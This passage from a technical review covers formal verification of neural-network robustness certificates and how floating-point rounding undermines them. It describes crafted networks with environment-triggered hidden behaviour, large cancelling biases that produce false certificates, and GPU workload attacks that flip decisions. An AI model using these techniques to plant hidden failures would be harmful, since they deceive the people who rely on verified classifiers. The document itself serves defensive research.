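These facts are undisputed, so the risk is that someone wrote one down incorrectly. The guarantee also depends on Dafny's verifier and the compiler being correct.

### Results

Tobler and colleagues tested the program on three networks that they had trained with the 2021 method, and compared it with the 2021 code on the same networks:

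| Test set | Radius | Certified, verified program | Certified, 2021 code | Verified robust accuracy | Time to calculate constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The verified program certified only 2 fewer images than the 2021 code on MNIST, 5 fewer on Fashion MNIST and 30 fewer on CIFAR-10, each out of 10,000. Some of the 2021 code's extra certificates may have been correct. So for networks like these, the 2021 code gave nearly the right figures, and its faults matter mostly when an attacker supplies the weights or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider the 2021 code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical or security-critical systems.

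The low figure for CIFAR-10 is due more to the network than to the proof. The 2021 code computed a verified robust accuracy of only 36.17% for the same network, while the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite at this radius is 78.1%, from a more advanced type of network. They suggest that simple networks like theirs may be unable to be both accurate and robust on this task. On MNIST, the best unverified result was only 0.3 percentage points higher than theirs.

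The calculation for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours on a laptop, largely because its images have about four times as many input values as those in the other two sets. Murray later reduced this to 19.5 seconds with double-precision arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. Retraining the network requires recalculating the constants. The verified program took about 8 milliseconds per decision, compared with medians of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks.

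The program handles only dense networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and they must use ReLUs and have no biases. Most image networks use convolutions, so the program can't handle them. Tobler and colleagues think biases would be straightforward to add and convolutions may be possible.

A more serious limit is that the specification describes a network that runs in real arithmetic. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as something established "by computation on the deployed model", and a deployed network rounds its numbers. The verified program cannot determine how far rounding has moved the scores it receives, or how far it would move them for a nearby input. Murray later found false certificates made possible by this rounding.

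### Checking the proofs of other verifiers

Marabou is a complete verifier whose code is too large to prove correct in practice. A version of it therefore writes out a proof of each result for a much smaller program to check. The original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it could contain errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote the new checker and proved it correct in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover.

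To show that a network is safe, Marabou has to show that no permitted input leads to a bad output. It splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU returns zero or passes its input through. Within each case, all the remaining conditions are linear. If they contradict each other, the Farkas lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is an obviously false statement.

For example, suppose a network's output is y = 2a − b, and in one case a is at most 0 and b is at least 0. A bad output would need y to be at least 4. Then −a, b and y − 4 would all be at least zero, and 2a − b − y would equal zero. The sum (2a − b − y) + 2(−a) + b + (y − 4) would therefore have to be at least zero, but it equals −4, so a bad output is impossible in this case. Finding the right multipliers (here 1, 2, 1 and 1) may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.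 The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

The Imandra program accepted all the proofs that Desmartin and colleagues checked, 276 about a network for predicting vehicle collisions and 180 about networks that steer a robot. Checks averaged about 25 seconds, compared with about 5.5 seconds for Marabou to find the proof and at most 0.03 seconds for the C++ checker. The networks had 137 and 32 ReLU neurons, while the smallest network in the Dafny tests had 1,024, and Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes. At this speed, such a checker is better suited to testing a network before deployment than to approving individual decisions. Its guarantee has the same gap as the Dafny program's, because Marabou's proofs also assume that the network runs in real arithmetic.

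Binarized neural networks avoid this gap. Every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1, so a neuron only has to check whether enough of its inputs have the right value, which requires no floating-point arithmetic. The radius is the number of input bits an attacker may flip.

Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, translate questions about such networks into logical formulas. Their solver looks for a permitted change that alters the decision and, if no such change exists, writes a proof of that. A separate program checks the proof. This checker is itself proved correct down to the machine code that the processor runs, so there is no need to trust a compiler.

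Of the 960 questions in the benchmark, 125 concerned decisions that no permitted change could alter. The system produced and checked a proof for 124 of these, or 99%, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. It can also estimate how many permitted changes alter a decision. With at least 80% probability, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The system completed and checked this estimate for 86% of all 960 questions, compared with 4% for the earlier method.

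Running the benchmark questions through the proof checker also exposed a bug in the solver. When the solver reversed the conditions on a neuron's inputs, it failed to update its record of which values to watch for, and so drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues report that the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

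## 2025: certificates for the model and the behaviour of the deployed program

The Dafny and Imandra proofs describe a network that runs in real arithmetic. In 2025 Szász and colleagues argued that this is the wrong thing to verify. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's exact scores, and practically sound if it bounds every score that the deployed program can produce. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and they knew of no verifier that was practically sound when the order of operations can vary from run to run.

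### The deployed verification problem

In the usual problem, a verifier has to show that no margin falls below zero for any input within epsilon of x. Szász and colleagues restate this for a network with weights θ in a deployment environment E. Since the order of additions may vary, the program can return several different lists of margins for the same input. They write r(x; θ, E) for the set of all lists that have any chance of occurring. The verifier must then show that

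for every x′ in E within epsilon of x, and every list z in r(x′; θ, E), no entry of z is below 0

where "x′ in E" means an input that the environment's number format can represent.

The deployed problem covers fewer inputs than the usual one, because a computer can represent only some of them. But each input may have many outputs, depending on the order of additions, and one rare order is enough to break the property. Rounding can also hide a violation, because an exact margin slightly below zero may be computed as zero, which counts as safe under the definition. So a proof that the exact model satisfies or violates the property doesn't prove the same of the deployed program.

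### What interval arithmetic can miss

Many verifiers use rounded interval arithmetic, which always encloses the exact result. But the interval may not contain the result the program computes, depending on the order of additions.

Suppose a verifier and a program both sum 1, 1 and 2^24 in single precision. The verifier adds the two ones first and gets exactly 2, then exactly 2^24 + 2. Neither addition needs rounding, so its interval is a single point. The program starts from 2^24 and adds the ones one at a time, loses both to rounding, and returns 2^24, which is outside the verifier's interval.

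If the verifier had added the numbers in the program's order, its interval would have run from 2^24 to 2^24 + 4, which contains both the exact sum and the program's output. Szász and colleagues prove that using the program's order always gives an interval that contains the program's output, because if two intervals contain the values the program adds, their outward-rounded sum contains the program's rounded sum. They also prove that if the environment allows every order, some sums have possible outputs outside the verifier's interval.

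A verifier could try to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, and calculate intervals for those. Sorting the numbers doesn't find these orders, because starting with the largest number doesn't always give the lowest result. It did in the previous example, but with 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2^24 + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, but have not proved it.

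Some verifiers widen each interval by an extra allowance for rounding, but this isn't enough either. A program that adds nine ones to 2^24 one at a time loses all nine. If a verifier adds the ones first, the lower end of its widened interval is still above the program's result. A verifier doesn't strictly need the extreme orders, though, because looser bounds on the rounding error hold for every order of addition. Murray later based a margin check on one of these bounds.

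### Networks that fail only in some environments

To test whether an attacker could exploit the gap, Szász and colleagues made five versions of an MNIST network trained for robustness, each with hidden behaviour. The environment triggers this behaviour regardless of the input image. Each version classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when the behaviour is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

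Two versions depend on the number format. One fails in single precision and works in double precision, and the other does the reverse. Three more depend on the order of additions. The researchers ran these in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. For one version, switching from single images to batches of ten in PyTorch on the same GPU raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

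They then gave the networks to ten configurations of well-known verifiers, with 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it reported that none of the images was robust.

| Hidden behaviour depends on | Environments in which it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | one of the two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
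| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In the number-format test, each verifier received the version that fails in a format the verifier does not use. Szász and colleagues call the four successes on the harder order-dependent network lucky accidents, because those verifiers are not guaranteed to cover every order.

The result for the hardest network is open to dispute because nobody has seen its certificates fail in a running system. Very few orders trigger its hidden behaviour, and none of the eight environments used one. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very hard to list the orders a complex environment might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. The number-format result is better supported because the failures occurred in ordinary single and double precision. Those failures are also easier to guard against,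 by running the verifier in the same format as the network.

All of this assumes an attacker who supplies the weights and knows enough about the deployment environment. The experiment did not show any naturally trained network behaving this way, and none of the ten configurations was a Lipschitz margin check. For people who train their own networks, how much scores vary in ordinary use matters more.

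### How much scores vary in ordinary use

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme tested 75 platforms and found that the same network and input can give different results on different machines, and sometimes on the same machine. On CPUs, the main cause was that platforms differed in how they used instructions that process several numbers at once. On GPUs, the main cause was that the software chooses among convolution algorithms while the program runs.

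The differences are usually tiny. In one example, two Intel processors labelled an image "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. On an image where "Shirt" and "Coat" were nearly tied, the Intel processors gave "Shirt" with 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gave "Coat" with 0.49999996.

Scores can also vary between runs on one GPU. Some GPU programs let many parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the order can change how the total is rounded. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured the effect on PyTorch operations. The average relative difference between runs was at most about 5 parts in a million. In a small network that classifies scientific papers by their text and citations,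 about 12% of the output values changed, and the average relative change was 2.6 parts in a million. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that was deterministic on Nvidia hardware but gave three different outputs over 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware.

Variation this small can flip only decisions that are almost tied. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested this with a double-precision linear classifier that takes 1,000 input values. When they simulated different orders of addition for inputs near the decision boundary, the flips stopped at an offset of 2.4 × 10^-9 from the boundary. In 1,000 real runs, the flips stopped at 0.7 × 10^-9, so repeated testing had missed the worst orders of addition.

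An attacker may be able to change a classifier's answer without altering the input or the weights. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in the background on the same GPU, which changed the order of additions in the classifier. By choosing the size of the matrices, they got the answer they wanted at least 82.7% of the time on inputs close enough to the decision boundary. Cloud customers who share a GPU could trigger the effect by accident.

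They also tested networks that classify papers, using 500 papers for each network. On average, the networks classified 405 correctly whether or not the order could vary, and 402 with the worst order that a search found. The losses were larger on inputs that an attacker had already altered, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. That figure is for the attack with background workloads, which they counted as successful on an input if at least 75% of runs gave a wrong answer.

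A margin check refuses nearly tied decisions, so variation of a few parts in a million should mostly affect inputs whose margin is almost exactly at the threshold. The wrapper might accept such an input on one run and refuse it on the next. Ordinary inputs rarely fall that close to the threshold, but attackers can search for inputs that produce different results on different machines. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes "Chimera examples", inputs crafted so that an unaltered network gives different answers depending only on which mathematical library runs it.

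### Reproducible language models

Language models have made run-to-run variation a practical problem, because one changed word can alter the rest of an answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recounts how the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this variation in 2025 to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The server's kernels, the GPU programs that each carry out one operation, may divide up a sum differently when the batch size changes. One user's scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even when each kernel returns identical results every time it receives the same batch.

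Thinking Machines solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so repeated runs agree to the last bit. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang adopted the approach, but it is slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that required reproducible output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%, because every request had to go through the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes padding batches to a repeatable size, which lets the server keep most of its fast kernels.

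Reproducibility of this kind depends on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports ten runs of a language model on each of seven Nvidia GPU products, with the batch size held fixed. All ten runs on a given product produced identical results. Results also matched between products with the same generation of arithmetic units, but differed between generations.

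Batch-invariant kernels give a verifier a known, fixed order of additions, which allows interval arithmetic to be practically sound. They don't bound the rounding error, so a score can still be wrong by the same amount every time.

### Fixing the program and verifying that program

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. The verifier would have to follow the exact order of operations, number format and rounding rules of one deterministic environment. Its certificates would no longer apply if the program moved to a different type of GPU or a software update changed the order of operations.

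The order of operations in the running program is often hard to find out. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the mismatch between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which lists the layers and weights but not the order of operations. The software that runs the network may then pick algorithms according to the workload, merge layers to save time, or use its own approximation of functions such as the exponential.

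Even choosing deterministic operations can be difficult. In their 2024 tests, Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they asked PyTorch for a deterministic version of one operation, and they warn that PyTorch's documentation may be wrong or incomplete. The slowdown varies greatly. Their deterministic methods for a plain sum were at most about 8% slower than the fastest method, but the deterministic version of another operation took 161 microseconds instead of 13. The network for classifying papers took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 2.2. A chip from the company Groq, which schedules every operation in advance, took 0.066 milliseconds. Two of the six researchers work for Maxeler Technologies, a Groq company.

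Careful rounding slows the verifier as well. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) tested several verifiers on nine problems, with five minutes for each problem and without the built-in attacks that some verifiers use to find counterexamples quickly. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward on a CPU, where it settled one problem. It doesn't control rounding on a GPU, where it settled three but got two of them wrong. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on GPUs too. It made no errors but settled only two problems, and its bounds are for the exact model, so it doesn't close the implementation gap.

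### Using integers

Integer addition is exact unless a number overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. In fixed-point arithmetic, a network uses integers to represent multiples of a fixed step. It still has to round when it multiplies, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification.

The coarser numbers can lower the network's accuracy, and verifiers built for real numbers don't apply directly. Cordeiro and colleagues list the alternatives, mainly integer programming and solvers for logical formulas. The guarantee also requires the network to use integers throughout, as the binarized networks do, but many models described as 8-bit still do some steps in floating point. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) studies 8-bit language models whose results differ between kernels.

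### Verifying the code itself

The most direct way to certify the deployed program is to verify its source code, including the effects of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing software verifiers can do this for C programs.

One of their examples is the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use because it takes less computation than the S-shaped functions called sigmoids. In exact arithmetic, its value never falls when x rises. In single precision, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof about real numbers would miss this decrease, but a tool that models floating-point arithmetic can find it.

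Manino and colleagues assembled 912 programs, from single functions to whole networks, about half of which violate a stated property. They gave eight verifiers up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave correct verdicts on about 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on about 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

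Nearly all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which in a wrapper would only cause unnecessary refusals. But one verifier, PeSCo, classified ten faulty programs as safe, which is the equivalent of a false certificate.

Size is the main obstacle to verification. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. One category contains small networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which are the most similar to the networks that margin checks use. Manino and colleagues report that ESBMC settled 16 of the 108 problems in this category. For networks with more than four neurons per layer, ESBMC found some violations but never proved that a property held.

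Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but only 114 correct ones. Cordeiro and colleagues consider automated testing currently more effective than code verification, although testing can't prove that a program has no faults.

A successful proof would cover only one C implementation and would not carry over to the same network running in PyTorch on a GPU. It would also rely on assumptions about how the mathematical library rounds. Manino and colleagues used C libraries meant for microcontrollers because PyTorch and TensorFlow behave inconsistently across platforms. Their results are therefore most relevant to small networks in embedded devices.

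## 2026: a margin check that allows for floating-point rounding in the network

Tools that verify a network's source code have so far worked only on small networks, but a margin check can handle much larger ones. In 2026 Murray, one of the three developers of the Dafny certifier, tested the check and found that the slack in its Lipschitz constant L doesn't always exceed the network's rounding error, so the slack alone doesn't guarantee that the check is safe. The November 2026 version of the paper adds an allowance for rounding and proves that the revised check is sound.

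### False certificates from a certifier with proved code

The Dafny certifier suits this test because it calculates in exact fractions and its code comes with a machine-checked proof, so a false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray attacked the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, one each for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The first search may use any image that the network's number format can represent:

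1. Start from a test image and use a standard attack to find a similar image that gets a different answer.
2. Search the line between the two for a pair of images on opposite sides of the decision boundary, where the certifier nevertheless certifies the first image at a radius equal to the distance between them.
3. Move the first image away from the second for as long as the certifier still certifies it at the new distance. This makes the false certificate's radius as large as the search can manage.

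Murray collected 30 such pairs for each network in single precision, and another 30 each in half and double precision. A separate check in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. So the slack in L doesn't reliably cover rounding error, even in double precision.

However, the radii for the single-precision networks were only about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change to one pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. Two different images of this kind are therefore always too far apart to form one of these pairs.

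The radii are this small because the slack in the threshold shrinks with the radius, while rounding errors don't. In the running example, L is 4. If the margin's true steepest slope is 3, the threshold of 1.2 at a radius of 0.3 is 0.3 higher than necessary, far more than any likely rounding error. At a radius of 10^-7, the threshold is only 10^-7 higher than necessary, and rounding the top score of 2.4 to single precision can by itself introduce an error of 1.2 × 10^-7.

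A second search used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. For each test image that the certifier certified at a given radius, it ran a 200-step attack from five starting points, rounded every image along the way to the 256 whole-number brightness levels, and ran the single-precision network on the rounded images. The search refuted none of the certificates for the three naturally trained networks.

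This doesn't prove that the certificates were true, because a search can miss a counterexample. It does fit Voráček and Hein's expectation that rounding would matter little in such networks. But they could not bound the errors for every network, and an attacker can exploit the lack of a bound.

### Large constants that cancel

Murray next added biases to the networks, which originally had none. Every neuron in the last hidden layer received the same large bias: one million for MNIST, three million for Fashion MNIST and four million for CIFAR-10. Biases in the output layer subtract the effect of these constants from the scores, so the additions and subtractions cancel in exact arithmetic.

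In single precision they leave rounding errors. Numbers near four million are 0.25 apart in that format. If a neuron's value is 0.1, adding four million gives 4,000,000.1, which the machine rounds to 4,000,000. Subtracting four million then gives 0 instead of 0.1. The output layer also adds more than a hundred products of this size, and each addition rounds again.

The same search at the standard radii now succeeded, refuting the certificates of 24 ordinary test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. In each case, another image with whole-number brightness values within the radius got a different answer.

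El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, measure this danger with the condition number of a sum, which is the total of the absolute values of its terms divided by the absolute value of the result. They show that the relative error in a neuron's output is proportional to this number. For 4,000,000 + 0.1 − 4,000,000, the condition number is about 80 million. Single precision has a unit roundoff of about one part in 17 million, so the error can be larger than the result.

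The certifier cannot detect the change, because it calculates L from the weights alone and biases don't affect L. The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases, so strictly it never applied to the altered networks. But the mathematics behind the margin check allows biases, and these certificates would have been true in exact arithmetic.

The altered networks do not behave exactly like the originals, because the large bias keeps every neuron in the last hidden layer positive, so the ReLU there has no effect. A bias of four million is also easy to notice, though an attacker might be able to hide it by spreading it over many layers, as Zombori and colleagues did with a much larger number.

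### Why a larger L doesn't help

Increasing L cannot account for rounding, because a network running in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant. Its scores change in small jumps, and a jump can occur between two inputs that are almost identical.

In exact arithmetic, a program that adds 1 to its input has slope 1 everywhere. In single precision, it rounds the result down to 1 if the input is 2^-24, but up to 1 + 2^-23 if the input is the next larger number, which is 2^-47 higher. Between these two inputs, the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. This ratio has a maximum only because a computer's inputs are discrete, and a margin check that used that maximum would refuse practically everything.

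Murray makes the same objection to DeepJ, a tool that bounds the slope near a given input. DeepJ can include rounding terms in its calculation, but they don't make the check sound for the running network either. The check has to subtract a separate allowance for rounding from the margin, and that allowance must not go to zero as the radius does.

### The rounding error in one sum

To calculate such an allowance, Murray starts with the sums of products inside each neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. The machine rounds each product once. On its way into the total, each product then takes part in at most n − 1 additions, each of which rounds again. So each product ends up in the total with at most n rounding errors, each of relative size u or less. This gives

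|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

plus a minute absolute amount for products very close to zero.

The argument holds for any order of additions, whether the hardware adds numbers one at a time or sums blocks in parallel and combines the subtotals. The certifier therefore doesn't need to know or guess the order, which avoids the difficulty that Szász and colleagues found with interval arithmetic.

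Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, proved that the factor can be simplified to n × u, again for every order of summation. For a plain sum of n numbers, it is (n − 1) × u. The actual error can come close to this bound. In the example where a program adds nine ones to 2^24 and loses them all, the error is exactly 9, and the bound for those ten numbers is 9 × 2^-24 × (2^24 + 9), which is just above 9.

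Jeannerod and Rump write that the bound generally "grossly" overestimates the true error of a sum. If the machine adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each of 784 products goes through only 11 roundings instead of up to 784, and the bound could be about 70 times smaller. A certifier that covers every order of addition can't use this smaller bound.

The number format makes the biggest difference. These are the values of n × u for the input layers of the image networks:

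| Inputs to the neuron | float16 | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.38 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 8.7 × 10^-14 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 3.4 × 10^-13 |

Murray's slightly larger factor gives 0.47 instead of 0.38 for MNIST in half precision. The certifier rejects any network with a layer where n × u is 1 or more, because the bounds there, though valid, are useless, so it rejects the CIFAR-10 network in half precision.

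*LAProof* (Kellison, Appel and colleagues, 2023) had already given machine-checked proofs of such bounds, and Murray builds on their library. By their theorem, the computed result for a whole layer equals the exact result for slightly different weights, again apart from the tiny amount near zero. Each weight differs from the original by at most a fraction (1 + u)^n − 1 of its original value. This form is convenient for a network because the altered weights can go straight into the layer's formula.

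### How the error grows from layer to layer

A layer introduces new rounding errors and also passes on the errors in its inputs. Let W be the layer's matrix of weights, z the exact output of the previous layer, and d the error in the computed version of that output. The exact calculation is W × z. The machine in effect calculates (W + ΔW) × (z + d), where ΔW is the small change in the weights. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

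W × d + ΔW × (z + d)

The first term is the old error after passing through the layer, and the second is the new rounding error. The certifier doesn't know d or ΔW, but it can limit their size. It uses these quantities:

- s, the spectral norm of W, which is the most that the layer can magnify a change.
- a, the spectral norm of W after removing all the minus signs. It is at least as large as s and can be much larger, because positive and negative weights may cancel in the result while their rounding errors don't.
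- k, which is (1 + u)^(n + 1) − 1. The extra rounding comes from adding the bias.
- r, an upper limit on the length of z.
- D, an upper limit on the length of d.

If b is the layer's list of biases, the limits for its output are

new D = (s + k × a) × D + k × a × r + u × (length of b)

new r = s × r + (length of b)

plus, in the first line, the minute term for results near zero. A ReLU changes neither line, because it doesn't round and never magnifies a difference.

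The calculation starts with D = 0 because the input is already in the network's number format. r starts at the length of the original input plus epsilon, so the limits hold for every input within the radius.

The running example has layers that magnify changes by at most 2 and 1.25. Suppose the first layer has 784 inputs, the length of the input is 10, a is 10 for the first layer, and there are no biases. In single precision, k is 4.7 × 10^-5. The first layer's error is then at most 4.7 × 10^-5 × 10 × 10, or about 0.0047. The second layer can magnify this to about 0.0058. If the second layer has 128 inputs and its a is 1.7, it adds about 0.0003 of rounding error, for a total of about 0.0061.

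In half precision, the first layer alone would have an error limit of about 47, more than 30 times the margin of 1.4. In double precision, that limit would be about 10^-11.

The attack with large biases can't produce a false certificate here, because the recurrence makes the output layer's rounding allowance grow in proportion to r. A bias of four million in each of 128 neurons makes r about 45 million.

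### Ruling out overflow

All these error bounds assume that nothing overflows. A test run on the original input can't rule out overflow, because the computation may overflow on another input within the radius.

The certifier therefore checks in advance that no layer can overflow for any input within the radius. The computed input to a layer has a length of at most r + D. Multiplying this by the length of a neuron's row of weights gives a limit on the sum of the absolute values of its products. The check uses absolute values because a running total can overflow even when later terms would bring it back down. The limit, plus allowances for rounding and the bias, must be below the largest finite number in the format. A similar condition applies to the largest single product.

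The overflow check for a layer uses D, and the formula for D is valid only if there is no overflow. The certifier avoids circularity by going through the network one layer at a time. D starts at 0, so the first layer's check needs no error bound. Once that layer passes, its D is valid and the certifier can use it to check the next layer.

### The new check

The last step converts the error in the final hidden layer into an error in the margin. As before, the error that the output layer inherits affects the margin only through the difference between two rows of weights. In the example, these rows are (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5), and their difference has length 1.6. The inherited error in the margin is therefore at most 1.6 × 0.0061, or about 0.0098.

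The output layer's own rounding errors need different treatment. The second weight is 0.5 in both rows, so it cancels out of the exact margin, but the machine calculates and rounds the two scores separately, and their rounding errors may not cancel. For these errors, the certifier adds the absolute values of the two rows instead of subtracting one row from the other, which gives (1.6, 1.0), with a length of about 1.9. The extra error here is negligible because each sum has only two terms.

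Write M(x) for the margin that the machine computes, and m(x) for the exact one. The certifier can observe M(x) for the original input x. It has to guarantee that M(x′) is positive for every x′ within epsilon of x. It gets there in three steps:

- M(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, where E_ball limits the rounding error in the margin for every input within the radius.
- m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L × epsilon, which is the original margin check.
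- m(x) ≥ M(x) − E_centre, where E_centre limits the rounding error for x itself.

The first step crosses from the running network to the exact one, because only the exact network has a useful L. The third step crosses back. Together they give the new condition:

M(x) − L × epsilon − E_centre − E_ball > 0

If this holds for every rival and the overflow checks pass, Murray's theorem guarantees that the running network makes the same decision for every input within the radius that can be represented in its number format. These are the only inputs within the radius that the deployed network can receive.

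In the example, E_centre is about 0.0098 and E_ball is slightly larger, about 0.0101, because r starts at 10.3 instead of 10. Together they are about 0.02. Subtracting this and L × epsilon, which is 1.2, from the margin of 1.4 leaves about 0.18, so the wrapper accepts the decision.

A total error bound of 0.05 would leave 0.15, and the decision would keep its certificate. A total of 0.25 would leave −0.05, so the wrapper would have to refuse a decision that the original check accepts, although it could still accept that decision at a smaller radius. If the bounds stayed the same, the largest radius would fall from 0.35 to about 0.34 with the 0.05 total and about 0.29 with the 0.25 total.

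Every decision that passes the new check also passes the original one, so the certificate also holds for the network in exact arithmetic. A certificate for single precision also covers the same weights in double precision, where every error bound is smaller, but not in half precision. Switching to a coarser format requires new certificates, because the network could fail in that format alone, like the networks described by Szász and colleagues.

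The theorem holds for any constant L that is valid within the radius, so a tighter local one could make up for some of the certificates lost to rounding. Murray uses global constants because the certifier needs to calculate them only once per network.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the two searches. On the networks with large biases, it certified nothing at the standard radii, because its error bounds exceeded the margins even for decisions that were stable.

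### Spectral norms without exact fractions

The new check needs two spectral norms per layer, one for the weight matrix and one for the matrix of the weights' absolute values. Simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm give safe upper bounds, but on these networks they overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, these overestimates would make L between ten thousand and ten billion times too large.

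Tobler and colleagues obtained tight bounds by Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took many hours for CIFAR-10. Murray does the slow step, multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, in hardware double precision. Each entry of the product is a sum of products, so the error bound for sums applies to it. The program bounds the error of the whole product and includes that bound in the result.

The rest of the calculation uses exact fractions and follows the Dafny program, except that it rounds each rescaled matrix to double precision instead of cutting the entries off after 16 decimal places. If any double-precision result is infinite, the program does not issue a certificate.

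Transposing a matrix doesn't change its spectral norm, so the program can choose which of two products to calculate. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, so one product would have 3,072 rows and columns and the other has 512. Calculating the smaller one reduces the time for this layer from minutes to seconds. The final bounds agree with those from exact fractions to within 4 parts in 100 billion per layer.

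### What Rocq checked and what it didn't

Murray wrote the proofs in Rocq, formerly called Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. But Rocq checked the theory, not the certifier that people would run:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Error recurrence, overflow check and new margin check | Rocq proof |
| Gram iteration in double precision | Rocq proof |
| Standard facts about the spectral norm | Assumptions |
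| Orders of addition other than one after another | Textbook proof |
| Runtimes that replace tiny numbers with zero | Proof on paper |
| The certifier itself, about 2,000 lines of Python | Tests and an audit |

The proofs assume that the spectral norm exists and has nine familiar properties, such as never exceeding the Frobenius norm. They also use six general axioms from Rocq's library. As with the Dafny certifier, the main risk is a mistake in writing one of them down.

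The Python code is a bigger concern because it has not been proved correct. The 2021 certifier of Leino and colleagues rested on a correct theorem, but its code still certified tied scores. Murray tested the part of the new code that does the original margin check, and on the three image networks its output exactly matched that of the Dafny certifier, whose code is proved. The new rounding terms have no such reference to be tested against, because the Dafny certifier ignores rounding in the network, and they have only been carefully audited. Generating the program from the proofs would close the gap between the proofs and the code, but Murray leaves that to future work.

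The Rocq proof also covers only one order of addition, in which each product is added to a single running total. Kellison and colleagues proved that the bound for plain sums holds however the numbers are rearranged, but their proof doesn't cover a GPU that sums separate blocks and then combines the subtotals. The bound is well established in the literature for every order, so this gap in the machine-checked proof is not a reason to doubt the result.

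Some common software does not follow the rounding model. Very small numbers, below about 10^-38 in single precision, take longer to process on many machines, and some programs replace them with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn it off. The experiments therefore used numpy, a Python library for numerical work, to run the networks, after tests had shown that it followed the standard rules.

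A pen-and-paper proof extends the check to runtimes, such as TensorFlow's, that replace tiny numbers with zero. Each replacement adds an error of at most 1.2 × 10^-38, so the allowance for rounding hardly changes in single precision. A certificate with this allowance is valid whether or not the runtime makes these replacements.

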